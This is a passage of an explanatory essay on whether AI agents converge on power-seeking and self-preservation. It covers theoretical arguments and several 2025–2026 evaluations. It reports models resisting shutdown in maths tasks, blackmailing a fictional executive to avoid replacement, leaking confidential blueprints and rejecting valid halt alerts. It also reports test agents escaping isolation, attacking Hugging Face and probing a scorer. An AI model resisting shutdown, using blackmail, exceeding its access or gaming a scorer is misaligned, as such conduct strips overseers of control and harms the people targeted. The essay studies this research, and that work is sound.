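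A defender could try to close this gap by arguing that an agent keeps the most options open by taking as many resources as possible. Thorstad replies that people also value their options but aren't willing to cause a catastrophe to preserve them. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

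This objection works against treating the theorems as proof of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It does not remove the 2021 paper's more modest worry that designers who plan to switch off a misbehaving agent may be unable to. A fault that would otherwise have been easy to correct could then persist, and the harm would depend on the fault.

### Dreamland

In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large closed network of states, which he calls Dreamland. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other in one step, but it can never leave the network.

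Suppose Dreamland has twenty states and the world outside offers ten final states. The highest of the thirty rewards falls inside Dreamland in two thirds of the orderings, and in those the agent does best by going in. The reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown now implies that agents will tend to withdraw into Dreamland.

If defenders accept this prediction, the danger looks easy to remove, because developers could teach their agents about Dreamland. Defenders could instead reject it on the grounds that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, but then they give up the counting argument. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for rejecting the prediction.

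Rejecting it seems right, because an agent that wants paperclips gains nothing from ways of counting sheep, whether there are twenty or a hundred. If so, the agent avoids shutdown for the same reason as the coffee robot, that it cannot get what it wants while it is off, and not because of the number of states.

A defender could add that developers will mostly build agents with goals in the outside world, since such agents are the useful ones. This is plausible and would explain why those agents prefer the world to Dreamland. But it is a prediction about what developers will build, and counting states doesn't support it.

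### Why the swapped versions may not matter

Thorstad's remaining objection is to the swapping itself. If the robot in the corridor values shutdown at 3, the kitchen at 2 and the workshop at 1, it will shut down. Four of the six versions of its reward function would have sent it into the room, but the robot acts on the version it has. Thorstad calls facts about the other versions "motivationally inert".

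He considers whether those facts might instead show that the robot was lucky, and that slightly different training would have given it one of the other versions. If so, developers who trained many such robots should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad answers with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, a crime gets the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways of assigning these four numbers to the four acts. But adding crimes to the list does not make him much more likely to commit one, because he did not acquire his values by chance. He expects a superintelligent system to be able to learn, even from imperfect training, that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

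Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power, but that people do have other information, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. They added that this might be hard.

### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give the best reply to the objection about swapping in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They swap only the rewards that training leaves undetermined. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. The goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level fitted this training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

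Krakovna and Kramar consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but cannot reach any state it saw in training. Swapping rewards among the new states does not affect its behaviour in training, so the agent could have learned any of the resulting reward functions as its goal.

In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a state that it can enter immediately and stay in contributes ten times its reward in total. Whenever shutdown is the best choice, swapping its reward with that of such a state makes it better to keep running. So if there are n suitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine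 suitable states, that is at least 90%.

This partly answers Thorstad. He has been taught a lot about why robbery is wrong, whereas the theorem is about situations unlike any the agent has met. But the proof needs strong assumptions, most of them listed in the paper. For example, rewards can't be negative. If they could, an agent that expected only losses would do better to shut down.

The proof also assumes that shutdown is new to the agent. If developers often shut the agent down during training, those shutdowns help determine the reward that the proof needs to swap. The proof further assumes that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals.

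That last assumption is the hardest to accept. In unfamiliar levels, the CoinRun agent applied a simple rule that had worked in familiar ones, rather than acquiring arbitrary values. A system that had learned to accept shutdown in many settings might likewise accept it in a new one.

Training could also favour worse goals than a random draw would. Ngo and colleagues argue that a misaligned system that behaved well only to avoid penalties would still earn high reward, which would reinforce its misaligned goals. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of a random draw is too optimistic if that argument is right, and too pessimistic if systems usually generalise from training as their developers hoped. Finding out which is true requires evidence about how training shapes goals, because the theorem assumes the random draw and does not test it.

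### Turner's later assessment

Turner at first drew strong conclusions from his theorems. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He thought there was about a 70% chance that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course.

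But he already doubted the framework in 2021, when he told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective was "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want in a transformative AI.

Turner's doubts came to focus on what rewards do in training. The 2021 theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, a training algorithm uses rewards to adjust a network, and the resulting system may have a different goal. Turner and Tadepalli note that a capable training method need not produce a system that pursues reward in new situations. Turner has since called confusing reward with the agent's goal a serious mistake in the 2021 paper and a lesser one in its sequel. He still thinks the sequel is informative about agents that choose actions for their outcomes, such as how many diamonds the actions will produce.

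In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) also rejected a different argument, based on counting. According to this argument, training will probably produce a deceptive system because many more possible goals would lead a system to deceive its trainers than to be honest with them. He thought the argument provided almost no evidence that current training methods would eventually become unsafe.

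In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he also said there was no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. But he remained worried about governments misusing AI, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, and people turning models into agents and instructing them to complete large projects. Such an agent would have the same reason as the coffee robot to stay switched on until it finished.

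## What decision theory says when an agent's goals are unknown

Turner's later worry was about an agent whose goals people know, because they wrote its instructions. But the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold even when nobody knows what an agent wants. If all you know is that an agent is rational, what should you expect it to do?

Two philosophers have used decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, to assess the thesis, and they reach different conclusions. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), concludes that the thesis contains some grains of truth but is mostly false. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out to defend the grain of truth in it. Both assume that the agent maximises expected utility, though Tarsney is sceptical of the usual argument that any highly optimised agent must do so. Unlike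 Turner and colleagues, neither assumes that the agent collects rewards step by step.

### Drawing goals at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. For the sake of argument, he grants that Sia would have goals and that they would be unpredictable unless someone designed them carefully. He then treats Sia's goals as a random draw from all possible goals.

To do this, he gives each possible world a number, which is higher the more Sia wants that world. A world is the whole of history, including what happens after Sia's destruction, so Sia can want things it will not be around to see. He assumes that the numbers have the same average for every world, that each number is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that average, and that learning how much Sia wants one world gives no information about how much it wants any other.

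A world also includes Sia's own choices. Suppose Sia loves calculating digits of pi. Calculating without a break and stopping to gather hardware before calculating the same digits are two different worlds, and Sia can value them differently. Gallow argues that real decisions are like this, and that anyone predicting whether Sia will disempower humanity should allow for the possibility that it would rather get on with its calculations.

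Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. No option in a one-off decision can therefore have more than a 50% chance of being chosen, because Sia has to prefer the chosen option to every alternative. Gallow also proves a minimum chance for each option, which is 25% when there are three options.

Between those limits, the odds depend on how predictable each option is. Suppose one option leads to a single known world, and two others are gambles that each lead to one of four worlds with equal probability. A gamble's value is the average of its four worlds' values, and an average is less likely to be extreme than a single value. The known world is therefore more often the best of the three options (and more often the worst). If the worlds' values follow a bell curve, Sia picks the known world about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30%.

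Gallow doubts that this bias towards predictable options favours many of the goals on Bostrom's list. Sia can't easily foresee what it would do with a better mind or a new technology. The future may also be less predictable if a highly disruptive agent stays alive than if it dies.

### Keeping goals and keeping choices

Two more biases appear when a decision has several stages. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia can keep its present goals or change them, and then it chooses between two prizes, a and b. The new goals would make it choose a. There are three possible futures:

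- Sia keeps its goals and takes a.
- Sia keeps its goals and takes b.
- Sia changes its goals and takes a.

If the numbers for these three futures come from the same distribution, each future is equally likely to be the one Sia wants most. Sia can have whichever of the first two it prefers by keeping its goals, so it keeps them with probability 2/3. Gallow himself says only that the probability is above 50%. If Sia cared only about the prize, it would keep its goals whenever it preferred b and be indifferent whenever it preferred a. If it settled ties with a coin toss, it would keep its goals with probability 3/4.

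In other decisions, changing its goals may be the best way for Sia to achieve them. The result also depends on Sia judging every future by its present goals, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires this. Still, Gallow thinks keeping one's goals is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

The other bias is towards choices that leave more options later. Suppose a game offers a different prize on each of five days, and taking a prize ends the game. Sia's favourite is equally likely to be any of the five, so Sia takes the first day's prize with probability 1/5 and waits with probability 4/5. Gallow finds this bias in agents that stick to a plan and in agents that reconsider at every step.

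### Why Gallow finds no bias towards survival

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette as a counterexample to the idea that agents are biased towards survival because staying alive usually gives them more choices later. The agent, Sia, can either end the game safely or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of destroying it. If it pulls the trigger and survives, it faces the same choice again.

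Suppose the game allows at most nine trigger pulls. Sia then has ten plans, from stopping before the first pull to stopping after the ninth. If it is equally likely to favour any of them, there is a 90% chance that it pulls the trigger at least once. Pulling the trigger is dangerous but leads to more choices, so here the bias works against survival.

In real cases, an agent rarely gains extra choices by risking its existence. But the example shows that a bias towards more choices isn't the same as a bias towards staying alive, and that the two coincide in some decisions but not others.

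Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies that the case for survival needs no probabilities over goals, because any agent whose goal requires it to keep running has the same reason to avoid shutdown as the coffee robot. However, this assumes that the goal requires the agent to keep running, and Gallow asked what to expect when nobody knows such facts about the goal. Clark also concedes that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

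### Why a bias is not a prediction

Gallow explains that his biases predict very little about what an agent will choose. He counts an option as favoured if its probability is above 1/n when there are n options, so a favoured option can still be very unlikely. For example, someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, an agent could be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

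The biases can also conflict. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to remove them would depend on how they responded, which is hard to foresee. A world without people might also leave Sia fewer choices.

The comparison with a billion numbers works well for complete plans but less well for first steps. When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* for comment in 2023, one reader objected that he had compared the wrong things, because any two particular plans might be equally likely to appeal to Sia while nearly all the best plans begin by improving technology. In the game with five prizes, likewise, each prize has a 20% chance of being the favourite, but four of the five plans begin with waiting.

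Gallow had already told this reader that he did not know what would happen in such cases. An early step that opens up more choices is favoured because it belongs to more plans, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them.

The reader then proposed a case without either effect. An agent can make small changes to the world, and improving its technology would make those changes ten times as large without changing the number of actions. Would a random agent improve its technology?

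That depends on Gallow's assumption that how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes another. Suppose an agent can set a room to any of ten temperatures between 20.0 and 20.9 degrees or, with better equipment, to any of ten spread between 0 and 90. If how much it likes each temperature is a separate random draw, it is equally likely to find one it wants in either set. But if it likes similar temperatures about equally, the first ten are nearly a single option, so it is more likely to find one it wants among the second ten.

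Other readers of *Instrumental Convergence?* also thought that similar worlds should have similar values. That seems right for most goals, and it means Gallow's model understates how useful wide-ranging control is. He told one critic that he had chosen the most natural probability distribution over goals he could find, and asked which distribution defenders of the thesis would use instead.

### Power as a range of possible results

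Tarsney begins with a decision tree, a diagram of an agent's choices and chance events that ends in a finite number of outcomes. At any point on the tree, the agent's plan for its later choices determines the probability of each outcome. Each such set of probabilities is a lottery. An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

His "random agent" cares only about the final outcomes, and its utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. First, swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is. Second, the distribution doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions. Third, the agent has no chance of being indifferent between all the outcomes. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

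Suppose someone ranks the positions an agent could be in. Tarsney calls the ranking convergent if it helps predict which of two positions a random agent will choose, and he distinguishes three strengths:

- Weak convergence: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one.
- Strict convergence: the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- Absolute convergence: the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

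To see how power fits these definitions, imagine an agent that can influence which of three firms, Able, Baker and Cole, wins a contract. It can give any one firm a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. Nobody else knows which firm it favours.

The agent is now offered extra computing power that would let it raise Able's chance to 80% but wouldn't help it with the other two firms. If it accepted, it could still bring about every lottery it could before, and some new ones. Tarsney calls this having more power by inclusion, and proves that such power is strictly convergent. An agent that favours Able takes the offer, and one that gains nothing from it tosses a coin. Since Able is the favourite at least a third of the time, the probability of taking the offer is at least 2/3.

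Suppose instead that the computing power lets the agent raise any firm it chooses to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. The range of lotteries now extends beyond the old one in every direction, a property Tarsney calls interiority. Every agent gains unless it is indifferent between all three firms, so power in this sense is absolutely convergent. He suggests that extra money or energy can work the same way, but admits that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that a resource helps with any end at all.

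An agent will also take risks to gain this kind of power. If its favourite firm winning is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the computing power raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8. It would gamble for the computing power if the risk of ending up with nothing were below 37.5%, because at 37.5% the gamble's expected utility is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as without the gamble.

Inclusion and interiority can't compare an agent that has influence over Able with one that has influence over Baker. To allow such comparisons, Tarsney defines permuted inclusion, which ignores the names of the outcomes. Under this definition, one position has at least as much power as another if some relabelling of the outcomes makes its lotteries include all of the other's.

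Permuted inclusion ranks more positions but supports weaker predictions. Suppose one route gives Able a 1/2 chance, Baker 1/3 and Cole 1/6. The other also gives Cole 1/6, but lets the agent choose between giving Baker 1/2 and Able 1/3, or Baker 2/3 and Able 1/6. If you swap the names Able and Baker in the first route, the second route offers the same odds plus another option. But an agent that prefers Able to Baker takes the first route and an agent that prefers Baker takes the second, so each route has a 50% chance of being chosen. The extra option helps only agents that would have taken the second route anyway. Permuted inclusion is therefore only weakly convergent. Tarsney gets strict convergence back by requiring that the larger range extend beyond the relabelled one in every direction.

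### Where Tarsney and Gallow part

Tarsney concludes that survival is convergent because a destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, the one that results from its doing nothing. A surviving agent can usually do nothing too, and it has other options. So survival gives at least as much power by inclusion, and typically more power by interiority too. Similar reasoning applies to information, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can still act as if it hadn't learned it.

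Tarsney's argument assumes that an agent's goals concern only the final outcome, not how it came about. It also assumes that a surviving agent can reproduce whatever would have happened after its destruction, which Tarsney acknowledges is an idealisation. Gallow makes neither assumption. He treats an outcome that follows Sia's shutdown and the same outcome with Sia still running as different worlds, and Sia may want one much more than the other.

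In a simple case with no ties between outcomes, shutdown leads to outcome X, while staying on lets the agent choose between X, Y and Z. In Tarsney's model, the agent likes X best a third of the time, and then tosses a coin to decide whether to stay on. Otherwise it stays on, so the probability of staying on is 5/6. Gallow's model has four worlds, because X after shutdown counts as different from X after staying on. If the values Gallow's agent, Sia, assigns to these worlds come from the same distribution, Sia stays on with probability 3/4.

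The gap is small because Gallow's bias towards more choices also favours survival here. Russian roulette doesn't contradict Tarsney either. The safe option ends the game, so it doesn't let the agent bring about everything it could by playing on, and his definition of power by inclusion doesn't rank one option above the other.

The difference is larger when staying on extends the agent's range in every direction. Tarsney's agent is then certain to stay on, whereas Sia might still prefer a world in which it shut down. Tarsney accepts that an agent could be averse to seeking power, and that no goal would then be absolutely convergent. But if nothing is known about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so he thinks such agents might still be more likely than not to choose power.

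Gallow also needs his numbers to be probabilistically independent of one another, and Tarsney doesn't. Tarsney's condition about swapping utilities still prevents him from giving similar outcomes especially similar values, so his argument is open to much the same complaint. But Tarsney's proofs for inclusion and interiority don't use that condition, so they would still hold if an agent liked similar temperatures about equally.

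### Options that power cannot rank

Most real choices involve trade-offs, where neither option includes everything the other offers. Tarsney proves that, given how little he assumes about goals, no measure of power that ranks all options is even weakly convergent.

Suppose there is a fourth firm, Dale, and the agent can choose between two tools. With one, it can rule out any one firm, leaving each of the others a 1/3 chance. With the other, it can give any one firm a 1/2 chance, leaving each of the others a 1/6 chance.

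| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it rules out a firm | Chance of success if it boosts a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Any firm except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| One firm only | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the first tool, and one that is hard to please wants the second. Someone who knows only that the agent is rational can't say which tool it will probably choose, so neither tool is more powerful in a sense that would help predict its behaviour.

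To predict the agent's choice, we would have to know something about how it got its goals. A reader of *Instrumental Convergence?* went further, arguing that the only non-arbitrary probabilities are those that come from how AI systems are actually trained, and that it is far from obvious that training favours dangerous goals. The argument seems right for choices between tools like these, which could include many of the choices a real system faces, but it matters less when one option is better for almost any goal.

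### Weak systems and very strong ones

Tarsney argues that the trade-offs matter less as an agent approaches absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that cares only about outcomes, no position is better than absolute power, whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive.

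How much an agent would risk to gain near-absolute power depends on what it can expect without trying. Suppose such power is worth 0.99 to the agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the agent can expect 0.3 without trying, it will try whenever its chance of success is above about 30%. If it can expect 0.95, it will try only if its chance is above about 96%.

Most systems that could gain only a little power are in a different position. An agent that manages a company's accounts might get more computing power by taking it from another department, but it would then face delay or lose its access. Neither option is better for every goal, so the agent's training and instructions are better evidence of what it will do than the theorems are. Tarsney expects the same difficulty even with capable agents if they have many powerful rivals, because seeking power would then be risky and close off other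 things they might want.

In a reply to critics of their paper on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that Gallow's result weakens some traditional arguments when nothing is known about an AI's goals. But they point out that more can be assumed about its surroundings. If people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems and frustrated most of their goals, those systems would have more to gain from power. In the example above, their expectations would be nearer 0.3 than 0.95. Cappelen and colleagues also note that countries often keep the peace because each fears the damage another could do, but that people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

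Gallow would disagree with part of the argument about strong systems. People have suggested to him that a superintelligence would be more willing to acquire resources because it could do so easily. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say that the drawbacks are small without knowing the agent's desires. Greater ability makes failure less likely, but it needn't make Sia mind interrupting its calculations any less. This is a good reply for agents that care about how they spend their time, but an agent that cares only about the final result would mind an interruption only if it made that result worse.

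The thesis is therefore easier to defend for very strong systems than Gallow's verdict suggests, provided that their goals are mainly about results. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be random or nearly random, and he leaves open whether developers will manage to give them values that make them uninterested in power or safe to trust with it.

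He also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. This works only because the others would give way. If people's goals conflicted with a powerful AI's and they refused to defer to it, the AI could be sure of achieving its goals only if they couldn't stop it.

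## What tests of current AI systems show

Gallow and Tarsney ask what an agent would do if nobody knew its goals. Researchers can also test real systems by telling them they are about to be shut down and recording what they do. Most of these tests use language models that can run commands or send emails, and some of the models have acted to keep themselves running.

There are at least three possible explanations for a model resisting shutdown. The model may reason that it can't finish its task once it is off, as the coffee robot would. It may be imitating stories about machines that plead for their lives. Or it may have conflicting instructions, such as to finish some problems and to allow a shutdown that would interrupt them, and follow the wrong one. Under each explanation, the model's behavior should change in different ways when researchers change the goal, the wording or the stakes.

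| Explanation | Survival no longer helps the task | Instructions put shutdown first | The model faces deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the task | Resistance falls | Resistance falls if obeying instructions is one of the model's goals | Little change, unless deletion threatens the task |
| Imitating human writing | Little change | Depends on how closely the scene still resembles the stories | Resistance rises |
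| Conflicting instructions | Resistance falls | Resistance disappears | No change |

A model that valued survival for its own sake would behave much like the imitator, so these tests can't easily tell those two apart.

### Shutdown during a maths task

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

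Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). They built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a model as failing to comply if it even looked around before shutting down.

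| Version of the test | Share of runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority, with a reminder of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every one of 500 runs.

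A model that was imitating stories or valued its own survival should have resisted most when threatened with deletion, but the threat provoked no resistance. Gemini's written reasoning suggested confusion. In a third of the runs in which it disobeyed the original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a warning that taking the key will end the game sounds like part of the game.

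Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's own clarified instructions had been less effective, and this was also true in the DeepMind test. The two researchers also thought a mild preference for survival was still possible, but that this test was too noisy to detect it.

The results don't show whether conflicting instructions or reasoning about the task explains the models' behavior. Staying on no longer helps a model that has finished its task, and a model whose goal is to follow the user's wishes has no reason to resist once the user puts shutdown first. One commenter on the post therefore argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence all along, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. He expected this logic to grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks, and doubted that anyone could write a prompt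 forbidding every harmful action that might be useful.

In reply, one of the researchers distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because shutdown would stop its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model protect itself in any situation. He thought the maths test was evidence only for the narrow kind. The commenter answered that a model could conclude in each new conversation that survival was useful, and so seek it without any lasting wish to survive.

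Bostrom's definition supports the commenter's view, since it concerns what is useful for many goals, not a lasting desire. But the researcher's point matters in practice, because people can prevent much of the harm that instrumental reasoning might cause if they can set a model's goals and limits in plain language and it follows them.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes tests in which such limits often failed. Sixteen models from several companies each played Alex, an AI overseeing a fictional company's email. Alex could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace Alex later that day. In the main version, Alex also had the goal of serving American interests, a goal the company was abandoning.

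Anthropic ran this version 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4o did so in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick never did. No model blackmailed the executive when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

In another version of the test, which resembles offering the coffee robot a substitute, Alex had no assigned goal. According to the emails, its replacement would have the same priorities but perform better.

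| Model | Blackmail when the replacement had opposing goals | Blackmail when the replacement had the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

The last three models, unlike Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved as an agent would if it wanted to survive only for the sake of its goal. Some models' written reasoning expressed doubt that the replacement had the same priorities, which would be a reason to resist on behalf of those priorities. In other runs, models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

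Models also caused harm when their survival was not at stake. In one test, Anthropic guaranteed that Alex would stay in service. A rival company that shared Alex's goal then asked for confidential blueprints. Every model leaked them, in anywhere from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. Claude Opus 4 leaked them under each of eight different goals, but the rate ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was individual autonomy. That range supports Thorstad's point that what an agent does to reach a goal depends on what else it values.

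Conflicting instructions don't explain the blackmail well, because Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 37% of runs when Anthropic clearly told it not to use personal affairs as leverage.

The scenarios were highly artificial. The researchers revised them repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave, and they closed off honest ways to object. They also placed the information about the affair and the replacement close together, which may have hinted that Alex should connect the two. In a separate experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. More realistic tests might therefore produce more blackmail, although a model's stated conclusion may not reflect how it decided what to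 do.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this evaluation, with no blackmail. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the original behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The company found that training on examples of good behaviour was not enough, and that teaching Claude why bad behaviour was wrong worked better.

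Imitation would explain why Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail when its replacement shared its priorities. But Anthropic said only that it believes this is the cause, and removing the behaviour doesn't show what caused it. The perfect scores are also hard to interpret, because the scenario is now famous and newer models may recognise it.

Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes findings that models protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. This is even harder to explain as the result of a model's reasoning about its task than self-preservation is, because protecting another system helps with a task only if that system contributes to it.

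### The same decision from both sides

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent judgements rather than asking models whether they wanted to survive, because training teaches models to deny it. Suppose a company uses a system with an average test score of 80 and could switch to one that scores 82. The model answers whether the company should switch, first in the role of the old system and then in the role of the new one.

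A model that recommends keeping the old system, whether it is playing that system or the replacement, may be too cautious, but it is consistent. The model's self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it instead recommends whichever system it is playing.

The researchers tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios in which the new system was up to five percentage points better on average. Thirteen models had rates above 40%. Grok 4 Fast without reasoning had the highest rate, at 78%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models were most inconsistent when the new system was less than two points better. They often objected to the cost of switching when playing the old system but dismissed the same cost as negligible when playing the new one.

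A model could produce this pattern by arguing for whichever role it was given, without any wish to survive. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that the rate does not reveal motives. But they also asked each model to judge the same scenarios as an outsider. Its verdicts tended to match those it gave as the new system, while the most biased models' answers as the old system matched their outsider verdicts poorly. So the inconsistency came mainly from models resisting replacement when they played the old system.

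The effect of reasoning is harder to reconcile with the thesis. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a rate of 70% when it did little reasoning before answering and 38% when it did a lot. If the models were working out that survival was useful, more reasoning should have made them resist more. They may instead have worked out that the researchers were testing them. Adding the sentence "This is an evaluation" lowered the rate from 33% to 20% for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering, but didn't lower it for the version that answers directly.

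Here too, instructions reduced the bias but did not always remove it. Telling Qwen3-30B to accept replacement cut its rate of bias from 77% to 32% for the version that answers directly and from 33% to 3% for the version that reasons.

A low rate can also reflect poor judgement. In another test, which used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores.

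### Routine work on a server

In these experiments, a model directly faces its own replacement or shutdown. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) instead looked for power-seeking during ordinary work. The researchers gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, routine jobs on an isolated Linux computer, such as setting up a user account. Extra access or resources could have been useful, but no job required them. Power-seeking meant acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the job needed.

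The researchers found very little power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was both the judge and one of the seven models tested, flagged 51 of the 2,800 completed tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often started the next job without permission, apparently from confusion. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers also explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek more access and persist when told to stop, and the judge flagged every one of those runs.

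In half of the main experiment, the models were warned that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the automatic checks on their work. On its own, this warning did not increase power-seeking, which the judge flagged in 1% of tasks with the warning and 2% without it. But when Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell below the threshold, it sometimes went back to repair earlier jobs and openly gave the threat as its reason. This is survival as an instrumental goal, or something very like it, and it led the model to do more of its work properly.

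The rates are low partly because Azarm and colleagues recorded refusals of a security alert separately, as resistance to goal modification. The alert carried a valid code and told the models to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected between 60% and 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The output of both models included doubts that the alert was genuine. Conflicting instructions explain this better than a wish to survive does, but an operator trying to stop a malfunctioning system would have the same problem whatever the system's motive.

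Short tasks may also leave too little time for extra power to become useful. The judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer. Azarm and colleagues suggest testing models over days or weeks. The study was also limited because it used a single judge and people checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge labelled harmless.

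### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

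Learning how the scorer worked was clearly an instrumental goal, but it may not have been convergent in Bostrom's sense. His list includes better information as part of cognitive improvement, and agents with many different tasks all sought the same information here. However, they had much the same aim, a passing score, which could explain why they all wanted it. The incident therefore shows convergence across tasks more clearly than across a wide range of final goals.

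METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this unless it expected something in return. Whatever their motive, the agents caused real damage while pursuing something other than survival. Tests that measure only resistance to shutdown would miss this behaviour.

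### How much the evidence supports

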